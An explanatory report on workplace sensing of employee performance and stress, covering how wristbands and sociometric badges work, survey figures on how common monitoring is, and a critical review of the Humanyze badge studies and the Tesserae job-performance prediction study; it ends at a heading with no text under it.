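# Workplace sensing of employee performance and stress: how it works, whether it helps, and how it is limited

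## What workplace sensing measures and who is subject to it

Workplace sensing uses sensors to record what employees do at work or what state they are in, and software to estimate their performance, stress or fatigue from the recordings. The sensors may be in a wristband, identity badge, phone, barcode scanner, truck cab or office ceiling. Employers use the estimates to set the pace of work, prevent accidents and appraise staff. University researchers use them to find out how much such data can reveal about a person's working life.

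Behavioural sensing means inferring from sensor data what a person does or how they are. Much of it is passive. *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace* (Nepal, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) defines passive sensing as collecting data on people where they are, without requiring them to interact with any device or person. For example, a wristband can record a worker's pulse all day, whereas a daily stress questionnaire isn't passive because the worker has to answer it. Ambient sensing uses devices in the building, such as cameras, microphones and location beacons, instead of devices on the body. Real systems combine ambient and on-body devices, as when receivers on the walls pick up the signal from a Bluetooth tag that a nurse wears.

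A sensor records everybody on every shift, and the employer can keep the record, whereas a supervisor walking the floor watches only some people some of the time but can stop to ask why a job is taking so long. Sensing also differs from logging what people do on a computer, though both count as electronic monitoring, meaning any use of technology to record and analyse employees' work behaviour. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, separates physical monitoring from activity monitoring. Physical monitoring tracks workers' location through cameras, sensors and GPS, and is typical of transport, mining and manufacturing. Activity monitoring covers keystrokes, e-mail and internet use, and is typical of finance and public administration. A separate category, time monitoring, covers working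 hours and entry cards. Barcode scanners are hard to place in this scheme because the worker uses the scanner to move a parcel, and the record of her speed is a by-product.

### How a measurement becomes a decision

Ana is an invented nurse whose hospital gives ward staff a wristband and a Bluetooth tag to try to identify people close to burnout. Several of the hospital studies that Nepal and colleagues review used a similar set-up.

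Her wristband shines light into the skin and measures how much is reflected. Blood volume in the wrist changes with each heartbeat, so the reflected light rises and falls with her pulse. A motion sensor counts her steps. Her tag sends out a radio signal, and software assumes she is in the room whose receiver picks it up most strongly. Each of these measurements can fail for simple physical reasons. A loose band misses beats, and the software can place her in the next room if her tag is near a thin wall. In a year-long study of 700 office workers, Martinez and colleagues found that wearables can overestimate sleep, and they got better estimates by adding data on whether the person's phone was in use.

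Software then condenses thousands of readings into a few features, such as Ana's average heart rate on shift, her steps per hour and her minutes in each room. This loses much of their meaning. A run to an emergency, a fever and an argument with a doctor can all raise her average heart rate by the same amount. The same feature can also mean opposite things in different jobs. Nepal and colleagues give the example of phone use, which is dangerous for a delivery driver but may be exactly what a consultant should be doing. Some work does not affect the features at all. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), the pharmacist Lannie Duong describes a clinic that timed her calls and appointments and asked in her evaluations why she took so long. She often worked through interpreters, which the timings did not show.

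A model learns what the features mean from examples labelled with answers, known as the ground truth. At Ana's hospital, the answers come from an anxiety questionnaire that a group of nurses filled in. Other studies use job performance questionnaires or levels of the stress hormone cortisol in saliva. A model trained on a questionnaire learns to reproduce its results, including its faults. In one study of nurses, Feng and colleagues split the anxiety scores at the median, so half the nurses counted as anxious regardless of how anxious the group was overall. Employers' productivity benchmarks can also be flawed, according to seven of the 11 organisations that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed for *Digital Surveillance* (September 2025). The report also reviewed 122 studies. If a benchmark is based on a group with few older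 or disabled workers, many such workers cannot keep up with the "normal" pace.

Training searches for the combination of features that best reproduces those answers. The resulting model fits the people who took part, but it may not fit Ana if she works nights and they worked days, or if she takes medicine that slows the heart. In an eight-week study of 14 office workers, Soto and colleagues found that models fitted to one person outperformed a general model by up to 52%.

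The model gives Ana a score, say 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody has to choose the cut-off above which her name turns red on a manager's screen. Any choice involves a trade-off, because lowering the cut-off to catch more nurses who are struggling also flags more who are fine.

Finally, suppose Ana's manager sees the red flag and promotes a colleague who seems to be coping better. The hospital collected the data to prevent burnout but has now used them to decide a promotion. This is function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for, and it can happen even when every earlier step worked. The screen is also an automated decision system, meaning software whose output replaces or assists a manager's decision about a worker. Such systems introduce errors of their own. Eight of the organisations GAO interviewed said employers could misuse the data by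 making employment decisions without human review. One researcher described a hotel housekeeper who cannot finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor on the spot would hear the reason, but a housekeeper managed by software may just be reprimanded.

### How researchers score a model

Suppose the hospital group employs 1,000 nurses, 100 of whom are under severe stress. The model flags 250 nurses, of whom 70 are severely stressed and 180 are not. Those 180 are false positives, and the 30 severely stressed nurses it did not flag are false negatives.

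Accuracy, the share of all nurses classified correctly, is 79% here, but a model that flagged nobody would reach 90%. Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flags that are right (70 of 250, or 28%), and recall, the share of stressed nurses found (70 of 100, or 70%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.40 here. F1 also depends on which features the model uses. In a sleep study of 138 nurses, Feng and colleagues raised it from 0.62 to 0.77 by replacing the wristband's summary figures with recurring patterns in the data.

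AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen stressed nurse above a randomly chosen unstressed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing models but of little use to a manager judging a single flag, because it does not account for how rare stress is. If half of the 1,000 nurses were stressed and the model flagged the same proportions of stressed and unstressed nurses as before, 78% of its flags would be right instead of 28%.

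When the target is a scale rather than a yes or no, studies report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that its straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Feng and colleagues followed 84 nurses for ten weeks and could account for about 11% of the variation in a questionnaire measure of task performance, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.33. A correlation of that size can reveal a tendency across a workforce but is far too weak to rank two nurses. Their anxiety classifier was right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since the two classes were the same size.

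### What employers want from it, and the objections

In 2023 the White House asked the public about automated monitoring at work. GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024) sorts the 217 comments received from 211 people and organisations, including 91 workers. Because the commenters chose to write in, the counts show what they care about but not how common anything is.

Productivity was the most frequently mentioned use, with 76 mentions. Employers want to know how much work gets done and whether people are on task, and remote work has made them want this more. The argument for safety uses is that sensors detect hazards before people do, such as a gas leak or extreme heat around an oil worker. The argument for health uses is similar. A wristband can alert an assembly-line worker that their heart rate is too high and that they should take a break.

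Researchers also cite fair appraisal as a reason for workplace sensing. Nepal and colleagues note that performance reviews rely on the subjective reports of workers, peers and supervisors, and they hope sensors could provide something more objective. But most of the models they review use questionnaires as ground truth, so the training data is subjective too.

Privacy was the most common worry, raised by 87 of the commenters, and it covers monitoring of workers' bodies as well as their laptops. Coercion is harder to count, but an employer can make a wearable or a tracking app a condition of the job. Monitoring may also discourage workers from unionising, according to 31 commenters, and the same number said the tools may measure productivity incompletely or wrongly.

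Errors probably harm some workers more than others. Six of the 11 organisations in GAO's later report said that monitoring can harm the prospects of workers with disabilities, and five said the same of older workers, who may skip breaks they need for their health to avoid looking idle.

Monitoring tools can be put to uses they were not designed for, a problem known as function creep. The security industry's own trade associations told GAO that most of these tools were meant for safety and security and could do a poor job of measuring productivity. ABC News also cites an investigation by three universities, which found that some of the most common monitoring programs passed workers' names, e-mail addresses and other details to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

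### How many workers, and which

The best figures come from surveys of workers. Hertel-Fernandez (2024) reports on a July 2024 YouGov poll of 1,273 US workers, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, a California Labor Laboratory data brief by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, draws on a survey of 4,014 Californians conducted between November 2022 and May 2023.

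Two European surveys have larger samples. *OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025), a report for the EU's workplace safety agency, covers 25,688 workers in the 27 member states. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) uses telephone interviews with 70,316 people. The Joint Research Centre's brief is based on the same survey.

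| Source | What workers report | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hertel-Fernandez, US | Any electronic monitoring, some or all of the time | 68.5% |
| | Cameras on their work or workplace | 44.6% |
| | Electronic tracking of speed or quality of work | 36.8% |
| | Electronic tracking of location | 26.6% |
| Mac and colleagues, California | Employer keeps track of how quickly they work | 38% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, EU | Digital monitoring of working hours | 37% |
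| Joint Research Centre, EU | Monitoring by camera | 14% |
| Belli and De Keulenaer, EU | Digital monitoring of their own work and behaviour | 25% |
| | Monitoring of heart rate, blood pressure or posture | 7% |

The table's figures come from different questions, so they don't show that Americans are watched nearly three times as much as Europeans. The 68.5% counts anyone who said yes to any of four questions, including one about computer and phone use, and a security camera in a shop is enough for a yes. The European 25% comes from a single question about monitoring "of you personally". The California question does not mention technology, so it also covers monitoring by a foreman with a stopwatch. Hertel-Fernandez cautions that workers may also be unaware of monitoring, or assume it where there is none. *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), a California Labor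 Lab brief that links monitoring to stress, takes its "two out of three workers" from Hertel-Fernandez, so it is not a second source for the number.

The table shows that cameras and time clocks are common, while sensing of the body covers about one European worker in 14. That share ranges from 3% in Denmark and France to 21% in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. More people, 13%, use a wearable for their job, but their employers do not necessarily see the data.

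The two American surveys seem to disagree about whether monitoring varies by class. Hertel-Fernandez found similar levels of monitoring at every level of pay and education. Mac and colleagues found that Californians with a high school education or less were about twice as likely as those with graduate degrees to have their speed tracked. Differences in what the surveys asked probably explain most of the disagreement. Computer logging reaches well-paid office staff, which makes overall monitoring rates more even, whereas timing of work is more common in lower-status jobs. In California, 53% of people in manual labour and skilled trades reported being timed, against 28% in management, technical and legal jobs. European data show a similar but smaller gap, with 30% of manual workers and 23% of professionals and administrators reporting that their employer monitors their work and behaviour. The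 figures for bodily monitoring are 11% and 7%.

In the national survey, the gap is wider by race. About 82% of Black workers and 73% of Hispanic workers reported some kind of monitoring, compared with 65% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes this to the occupations and industries in which they work. The groups in the sample are small, so the exact gaps are uncertain. In California the range was narrower, from 33% of White workers to 42% of Hispanic workers, though Black workers were the most likely to agree strongly that their employer tracked their speed, at 20%.

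In the national survey, monitoring was above average in transport and warehousing, retail, manufacturing, health care and government, and below average in construction, farming and education. It varied more by size of organisation than between most sectors, with 88% of workers in organisations of 1,000 or more people reporting monitoring, compared with 43% in those with fewer than ten. Nationally, 85% of union members reported monitoring, compared with 64% of non-members, but in California membership made no difference to speed tracking.

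In California, 32% of remote workers reported that their speed was tracked, compared with 43% of people working in person. The widest gap was between secure and insecure jobs. Speed tracking was reported by 27% of people in a permanent, full-time, daytime job, 57% of those who could not stay in their job as long as they wished, and 59% of those who found work through an app. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that people with the least power in the labour market tend to be the "testing grounds" for more intrusive kinds of data collection. The California figures are consistent with her account, but they don't show which workers were tracked first.

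## Badges that record who talks to whom

The sociometric badge records contact between pairs of people, whereas Ana's wristband measures one nurse at a time. It hangs round the neck like a conference pass and records how long its wearer spends face to face with each colleague who also wears one. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab developed it, and in 2010 several of them founded Sociometric Solutions, later renamed Humanyze, to sell the analysis to employers. *The New Science of Building Great Teams* (Pentland, 2012) reports badge studies of about 2,500 people in 21 organisations. Alex Pentland directed the Media Lab's Human Dynamics Laboratory, which created the badge, and chaired the company, so the article is partly a case for the product.

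### From four sensors to a map

*Understanding the Link Between Changes in Social Support and Changes in Outcomes* (Waber, 2011) gives the fullest description of the hardware. It is the doctoral thesis of Ben Waber, who helped build the badge and became the company's chief executive.

The badge sends out an infrared beam every two seconds. Another badge picks up the beam only within about a metre and inside a 30-degree cone, so a detection usually means the two wearers are facing each other. Software adds up the detections to get minutes of face-to-face contact. In an earlier test, Choudhury and Pentland found that this kind of sensor caught about 87% of face-to-face interactions. The sensor misses people who talk side by side or with an obstacle between them.

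Bluetooth signals travel about ten metres in all directions. The MIT team had hoped to use them to tell which office people were in and who belonged to which conversation, but the range was too long. Instead, they counted two people as close together if their badges detected each other for more than 15 minutes in an hour.

Software uses the pitch and volume of the microphone signal to separate speech from silence. It infers a conversation when two people's patterns of speech and silence depend on each other, as they do when people take turns talking. An accelerometer measures movement 250 times a second, and the software averages these measurements into an activity score for each minute. A badge lying on a desk registers only gravity, so the record also shows when someone has taken their badge off.

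To make a map, the software fills in a grid with a row and a column for each person and the contact time of each pair in the cells. Drawn as dots joined by lines, the grid is a social network. Waber's main measure of how close-knit a person's part of the network is has the name network constraint:

cᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σₖ pᵢₖ pₖⱼ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of person i's contact time spent with person j, and k is any third person. Suppose Ana divides her time equally between two colleagues who never speak to each other. Each bracket is 0.5, and her score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If all three talk to each other equally, each bracket rises to 0.75 and her score to about 1.13. But a person with only one contact scores 1, so a high score can mean either a close-knit group or near-isolation.

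### The shared coffee break

The badge's best-known result comes from a call centre with more than 3,000 staff, run by a large bank in the north-eastern United States. Waber and three colleagues wrote about the experiment in 2010, and his thesis describes the design. Each worker had one 15-minute break a day besides lunch, and the bank staggered the breaks so teammates were rarely away together. In the first phase, four teams of about 20 people wore badges for six weeks. Waber then compared the network scores with average handling time, the usual measure of call-centre efficiency.

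Among the 68 people with usable data, those with higher constraint scores handled calls faster, with a correlation of −0.61, which is strong for this kind of research. The total amount of face-to-face contact had almost no correlation with speed (−0.06). But the badges detected an average of only about 20 minutes of contact per person over six weeks, so the maps were based on little data. A correlation also cannot show that close-knit groups make people faster, and four teams with four managers may differ for many other reasons.

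The second phase was meant to settle this. The bank gave two of the four teams simultaneous breaks, and three months later the researchers measured everybody again. The average constraint score had risen by 0.19, a statistically significant change. The two teams with staggered breaks could have served as a control group, but Waber reports only the overall change. He does not compare the teams or say how they were assigned to the two break schedules. He also could not report any effect on productivity, because the bank had not yet released the second set of figures. The thesis therefore shows that network scores rose after the change in breaks, but leaves open whether calls got faster because of it.

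A year later Pentland reported the missing result. Handling time had fallen by 8% overall and by more than 20% in the weaker teams. He mentions no comparison group either. Chance alone would also tend to produce a bigger gain among weak teams, since a team that does unusually badly in one period will usually be closer to average in the next.

A rough check against Waber's own figures suggests that Pentland's overall figure is possible on generous assumptions. In Waber's regression, each one-point rise in constraint went with a fall of 52 in handling time, which averaged 263. Even if constraint caused the whole difference, a rise of 0.19 would shorten calls by just under 4%, or by about 8% if the entire rise came from the two teams whose breaks changed.

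Later accounts are harder to reconcile. An article that Sampson (2015) reposted names the bank as Bank of America and says the shared break was added to the working day, whereas Waber describes moving a break that workers already had. The difference matters because extra rest might improve performance by itself. *Wearables at Work*, a student post on the Harvard D3 site, describes a comparison group with staggered breaks but says the change was to lunch. Humanyze's own account, *A U.S. Bank Improves Call Center Productivity and Employee Retention* (2021), gives no method.

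| Account | Productivity | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Waber | No second-phase data | Constraint score up 0.19 |
| Pentland | Handling time down 8%, and over 20% in weaker teams | Satisfaction up, sometimes by over 10% |
| Sampson | Up 10% | Turnover down 70% |
| Harvard D3 | Call completion time 23% better | Cohesion up 18%, stress down 19%, turnover down 28% |
| Humanyze | Up 23% | Retention up 28% |

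The 18% rise in cohesion matches Waber's increase of 0.19 on an average of 1.07, so at least that figure can be traced. The two 28% figures are not equivalent, because in a call centre that loses 30% of its staff each year, cutting turnover by 28% would raise retention by only 12%. Shared breaks may well be a good idea, and they cost little where other teams can take the calls, but the published evidence does not establish how much they improve productivity.

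### What the badges recorded in open-plan offices

*The impact of the ‘open’ workspace on human collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) used the badges to test the common belief that office workers talk more when there are no walls between them. The study took place at the headquarters of two large multinationals that were replacing cubicles with open-plan space.

At the first company, 52 employees wore badges for 15 working days before the move and another 15 about three months later. The researchers counted an interaction only when two people faced each other within ten metres and took turns speaking. Recorded face-to-face time fell by 72%, from 5.8 hours to 1.7 hours per person per day. Participants sent one another 56% more e-mails and 67% more instant messages. Executives told the researchers that productivity had fallen by the company's own measures, but gave them no figures to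 publish.

The second study followed 100 employees for eight weeks before and eight weeks after a similar move. It analysed 1,830 pairs of people and controlled for the distance between their desks. Face-to-face time fell by 67% to 71%, depending on the statistical model, while e-mail rose by 22% to 50%.

Neither study had a control group. At the first company everybody moved at once, so anything else that changed in those three months could have contributed to the fall. Finding nearly the same fall at a second company makes coincidence less likely, but both studies used the same kind of badge. Its infrared sensors miss people who talk side by side, and the second company had moved its staff from cubicles to shared tables of six to eight. If people at those tables turned their heads to chat without turning their bodies, the badges would have recorded less talk than there was. Bernstein and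 Turban got similar results with other distances and other rules for speech, but those checks cannot detect conversations that the infrared sensors missed.

People may also have worn the badges differently after the move. A visitor to another workplace with tracking badges wrote on the blog Higher Education Whisperer (2018) that staff tended to keep them covered except to open a door.

The e-mail figures come from company servers, not the badges, so they are good evidence that behaviour changed. But the increases were small compared with the supposed loss of conversation. At the first company, each participant sent other participants about four more e-mails and seven more instant messages a day, while supposedly talking for four fewer hours a day. It seems safer to conclude that open-plan offices failed to increase conversation, and probably reduced it, than to rely on the 70% figure.

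### Testing the privacy promises

Humanyze promised that the badge would record no words, that managers would see only group results, and that nobody would have to wear it.

Because of the promise about words, a manager could not use the badge to find out what employees had said about her. But tone and timing can be revealing even without the words. In the article that Sampson reposted, Waber says that the system analysed how loudly people spoke, whether they interrupted and whether they sounded stressed. In *Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (2026, first published in 2017), Martinez Mozos, Sandulescu and colleagues combined the badge's voice and movement data with data from a wristband. They could tell stressful tasks from neutral ones in a laboratory test of 18 people.

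Under the second safeguard, which Waber described to CBS News, employees would see their own data and the boss would see only graphs of groups. The early consulting work did not follow this rule. For a bank in Prague, Pentland's team drew maps of a nine-person team with each member as a lettered dot, and the bank's management showed its dashboards to all the teams. One dot was apparently the boss and two others his lieutenants, so colleagues could probably have identified them without names. Pentland writes that when the maps showed a quiet team member, the researchers would "dig down into their individual badge data". He suggests that leaders ask whether such people are right for the project, and imagines using badge data in performance reviews.

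Group averages reveal less about individuals than lettered dots do, but they can still expose someone in a small group. Humanyze promises in *Keeping Employee Privacy at the Core of What We Do* (2021) to remove any team with fewer than three members, so that nobody can infer whose data they are looking at. Suppose Dev belongs to a team of four, and the manager's report gives an average speaking time of 60 minutes a day. Dev then takes a week's holiday, and the average for the other three is 75 minutes. The full team's daily total was 4 × 60 = 240 minutes, and the total without Dev was 3 × 75 = 225. If the other three talked about as much as usual that week, the manager can work out that Dev speaks for about 15 minutes a day. Humanyze's rule allows both reports, because each covers at least three people.

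Dev's three colleagues could work out Dev's figure without waiting for a holiday. Each can see their own figure, so together they can subtract their total from the team's. Teams of four are not unusual. Pentland describes a German bank whose marketing department was made up of them. A higher minimum team size would help. In a team of 40 with similar habits, Dev's absence would change the average by only a minute and a half, which ordinary variation would probably hide. Adding random noise to the averages would also help, but enough noise to protect one person in a team of four would make the figures nearly useless to the manager.

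The third promise was that wearing the badge would be voluntary. Waber told CBS News that the company would not work with employers who denied staff the choice. In his thesis, he wrote that the call-centre employees "were instructed to wear" the badges all day, though this may describe the procedure for people who had agreed. Even when employees are formally free to refuse, a missing badge is easy to notice, which is a problem with workplace wearables more widely.

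Refusing a badge reveals more about an employee when few others refuse. In The European's *People analytics*, a vendor's spokesperson claims that 85% of clients' employees opt in. Suppose ten people in an office of 100 are secretly looking for other jobs, and all ten decline the badge. If 85 people wear it, ten of the 15 who refuse are job-hunting, and a manager who suspected all 15 would be right about two-thirds of them. If only 40 wear it, as in Bernstein and Turban's first study, the job-hunters are ten out of 60, and refusal reveals very little. High take-up also puts pressure on the five who refused for other reasons. They may wear a badge to avoid suspicion, which makes the remaining refusals even more revealing.

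### After the badge

Humanyze no longer sells the badge. By 2021 its privacy statement described measuring how teams used meeting rooms, e-mail and the messaging service Slack, and how much time they spent in meetings. Employers already have records of these activities. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work* describes a similar approach at Locatee, a Swiss company that uses door badges and Wi-Fi connections to report how often teams come in and how long they stay at their desks. Locatee's reports show totals, but they depend on behavioural profiling.

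This change removes the awkward request to wear a microphone, but also the most obvious way to refuse monitoring. An employee can leave a sociometric badge in a drawer but can hardly do the job without e-mail or a door card. Humanyze's privacy promise has also become weaker. In 2021 the company said that its data were anonymised, but in October 2024 it promised "100% pseudonymity by design". Pseudonymous data have a code in place of each name, and anybody with the key can reverse it.

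The new data also measure something different. Bernstein and Turban found that networks of e-mail and of face-to-face contact were poor substitutes for each other, and that changes in one did not predict changes in the other. In Waber's study of a German bank, changes in job satisfaction correlated with changes in face-to-face networks but not with changes in e-mail. Humanyze's founders had built the badge because they thought the most important communication happened in person, but the company ended up selling the kind of analysis that Pentland had ranked as least valuable. In February 2026 Livechain, a small American company, announced that it had agreed to acquire Humanyze by buying its senior secured debt with shares worth about $325,000.

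## Predicting job performance from phones and wristbands: the Tesserae study

Project Tesserae tracked about 750 American information workers for a year to find out whether phones and wristbands could predict their job performance. The output of information workers, such as consultants and software engineers, is hard to count. Tesserae followed participants at work, at home and while they slept, whereas the sociometric badge recorded contact between colleagues in the office.

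The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the study through MOSAIC, a programme that looked for unobtrusive, continuous ways to predict an individual's job performance. Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Business puts the 2017 grant at $8 million and traces the work to two Dartmouth professors. Pino Audia, who studies management, wanted to use wearables to understand white-collar work. Andrew Campbell, a computer scientist who had used phones to assess mental health, wasn't sure it could be done. They put together a team from several universities.

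The participants enrolled in 2018, so their year of data predates the pandemic and the spread of home working. Some of the equipment, such as a beacon on the office desk, would miss much of a hybrid worker's week today.

### What the devices recorded

*Differentiating Higher and Lower Job Performers in the Workplace Using Mobile Sensing* (Mirjafari, Masaba and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the set-up. Each participant wore a Garmin Vivosmart 3, a fitness band that recorded heart rate, steps and sleep. The band also gave a stress score, which Garmin calculates from heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) using an undisclosed method. An app on the participant's own phone logged location, movement, light levels and each time the phone was locked or unlocked.

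Participants also had four Bluetooth beacons: one on the office desk, one near the front door at home, one in a bag or wallet, and one on a keyring. When the phone picked up the desk beacon, the software counted the participant as at the desk. It counted a gap in the signal as a break, although the participant might have been in a meeting.

The researchers calculated 296 features from all this data. For phone unlocking, they took the number of unlocks on a given day, the average for the previous week, the variation from day to day, and the difference between weekdays and weekends. They also divided the day into night, working hours and evening, so the model could treat unlocking a phone at 11 a.m. differently from unlocking it at 11 p.m.

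Workers chose whether to take part and could earn up to $750. They received the full amount if they supplied at least 80% of the expected data. The researchers stored the data on their own servers. An employer that made the same devices compulsory would get data from less willing people.

### The workers rated themselves

The ground truth for job performance came from participants' ratings of themselves, not from supervisors, sales figures or production records. Participants rated their performance three times a week for the first 60 days, using four questionnaires. Two covered assigned duties, with items such as "Carried out the core parts of your job well". Another asked about helpful behaviour, such as praising a colleague, and the last asked about harmful behaviour, such as gossiping or ignoring a supervisor's instructions.

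Most participants thought they were doing well. On average, they rated themselves 12.6 out of 15 on core tasks and reported only about one of the eight kinds of harmful behaviour on a given day.

There was no accepted score below which a worker counts as a poor performer, so Mirjafari and colleagues used K-means, a clustering algorithm that puts each person in the group whose average scores are closest to their own. The researchers asked for two groups, starting one from the best scores and the other from the worst, and got 336 "higher performers" and 218 "lower performers". The scores were self-ratings, and most of the lower performers still rated their core tasks between 3 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. Their managers might have been satisfied with them. Self-ratings could also easily put a modest person who does excellent work in the lower group, or an overconfident person who does poor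 work in the higher group.

### The 2019 classifier

The researchers trained several kinds of model on data from 554 workers to tell the two groups apart. The best was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it. Its AUROC was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wristband data alone gave 0.72 and phone data alone gave 0.65.

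These figures depend heavily on how the researchers divided the data for testing. They split the 6,701 completed surveys into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test. But each person filled in about 12 surveys, so almost everybody appeared in both the training data and the test data.

Suppose Lena, a consultant, has a resting heart rate of 52, sleeps less than six hours a night and always gives herself top marks. If ten of her twelve surveys are in the training data, the model can learn to associate her unusual combination of heart rate and sleep with high scores. It can then predict her scores on the other two surveys by in effect recognising Lena, without having learned anything about what makes a good consultant.

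Mirjafari and colleagues were aware of the problem and also tested the model on people who were not in its training data. They write that it "did not perform as well as we anticipated", but give no figure. They suggest that bias in the self-ratings may be to blame. That is plausible, and it makes the 0.83 less impressive, because a model trained on Lena's earlier surveys can learn how generously she rates herself but cannot do the same for a new person. The researchers also scored the two tests differently. For the headline result, they averaged the model's predictions over all of a person's surveys, which smooths out errors, but they scored the test on new people one survey at a time.

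Predicting performance at a new firm would be even harder. The paper reports no test of a model trained at one company and used at another, and its results give reason to doubt that this would work. In the sample as a whole, higher performers were more active on the days they filled in surveys than in the week before. At the technology company, higher performers were less active than their colleagues during working hours. A model that associated activity with high performance could therefore underrate that company's better engineers.

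### What an AUROC of 0.83 would mean for a manager

Suppose that the model did work just as well at a new company, and that the self-ratings were correct. To see how useful it would be, assume that its scores for low performers and for everybody else follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then depends only on the distance d between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

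Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.83 gives a d of about 1.35. If the manager puts the cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages, each average is about 0.675 standard deviations from it, and Φ(0.675) is 0.75. The model then flags 75% of the low performers (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 75% of the others (its specificity).

In a company of 1,000 workers, 100 of whom are low performers, it would flag 75 of the low performers and miss 25. It would also flag a quarter of the other 900 workers, or 225 people. The manager would have a list of 300 people, three-quarters of whom were not low performers.

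A stricter cut-off has limited benefit. If the manager allows no more than 5% of the adequate workers to be wrongly flagged, the same curves give 45 false alarms and find only about 38 low performers. More than half of the people flagged are still adequate workers, and the list misses the other 62 low performers.

The published results look much better than this. At one cut-off, 80% of the people the model labelled as lower performers were in the lower group, but the paper's other figures imply that about half of the people in that test were lower performers. The model found 64% of them and mislabelled 16% of the higher performers. With the same error rates in a company where 100 of 1,000 workers are low performers, it would flag 64 people correctly and 144 wrongly, so 31% of its flags would be right.

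An employee on the list of 300 has a 25% chance of being a low performer, compared with 10% for employees overall. That might be enough to decide where to offer extra training, but it would be a terrible basis for dismissal. Nepal and colleagues, whose survey of workplace sensing includes several Tesserae papers, similarly warn that average accuracy can hide the risk to individuals whom a model wrongly flags.

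### Predicting good days and bad days

Two years later, in *Predicting Job Performance Using Mobile Sensing* (2021), Mirjafari, Bagherinezhad and colleagues tried to predict changes within each person instead of differences between people. This reduces the problem with self-ratings. If Lena always gives herself top marks and a colleague never does, the model can compare each person's score with their own usual score.

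The researchers used four months of data from 298 of the workers. A day counted as an "improvement" if the person's score was at least one standard deviation above their own average, a "decline" if it was at least one below, and "no change" otherwise. These labels are slightly misleading because they compare a day with the person's average rather than with the day before.

Each person had ratings for only about 24 days, which is little data to learn from. The researchers therefore used the 96 days without ratings to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. To do this well, it has to find patterns that summarise many measurements, such as sleep, movement and heart rate tending to change together. Adding these compressed summaries to the original features improved the predictions by a statistically significant amount.

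The final model had an average F1 score of 75%, about 20 percentage points higher than a model that always predicted "no change". Such a model would score 53% to 58%, because between 66% and 73% of days were "no change", depending on the questionnaire. Nepal and colleagues instead use a baseline of 33%, the figure for guessing at random among three categories, which makes the improvement look too large. The result is still decent, but an average across the three categories doesn't show how well the model found the bad days, which a manager would care about most.

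The testing again favoured the model, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same people. For each person, they randomly assigned 80% of the days with a rating to training and the other 20%, about five days, to the test. The results were worse when they left whole people out of the training data. Mirjafari and colleagues conclude that assessing job performance in this way "is not simply generalizable from one person to another".

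So a new employee would have to rate herself for some weeks before the model could adapt to her and produce a reliable score from her wristband data. If she knew her employer would see the ratings, she would have good reason to inflate them.

### Predicting conduct from the commute

One Tesserae paper did test its models only on people whose data had not been used to train them. In *Assessing the Impact of Commuting on Workplace Performance Using Mobile Sensing* (2021), Nepal, Martinez and colleagues tested whether data from people's commutes could predict how they behaved at work. Stressful commutes might use up energy that people would otherwise put into their jobs.

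The study included 275 of the project's 757 recruits, those whose home and workplace the researchers could confidently identify from their phones' location data. This probably favoured people with regular routines over people such as consultants who travelled to a different client each week. Of the 275, 94% usually drove. For each person, the researchers averaged heart rate, stress, movement and phone use during the commute and in the half-hour before and after it. They also included the weather and how much the journey varied.

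Participants again reported the outcomes themselves. One questionnaire covered how often they engaged in harmful behaviour, which the researchers divided into harm to colleagues and harm to the organisation. The other covered how often they did helpful things their job did not require. The researchers trained models on everybody except one person, predicted that person's scores and repeated this for each participant. Their best model combined the predictions of three others. The table compares its average error, in points on each questionnaire, with the error from guessing the average score for everybody.

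| Outcome | Error from guessing the average | Error of the best model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour | 7.95 | 7.34 | 8% |
| Harm to colleagues | 3.94 | 3.58 | 9% |
| Harm to the organisation | 5.44 | 5.29 | 3% |
| Helpful behaviour | 8.43 | 8.01 | 5% |

The improvement is small. Nepal and colleagues emphasise that the model's errors were below 10% of the scores, but guessing the average also gave errors below 10% of the maximum score. They also report correlations of 0.52 to 0.54 between predicted and actual scores, but even a well-calibrated prediction with a correlation of 0.53 would have a typical error only about 15% smaller than guessing the average. One of the simpler models did worse than guessing the average on three of the four outcomes. Choosing the best of four models after seeing their results also tends to slightly overstate the chosen model's accuracy.

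Commuting data may well contain a weak signal about people's working lives, but it is of little use for judging an individual. The paper also did not measure job characteristics or satisfaction, either of which could affect both the commute and behaviour at work.

### Why phone use and sleep are poor grounds for judging people

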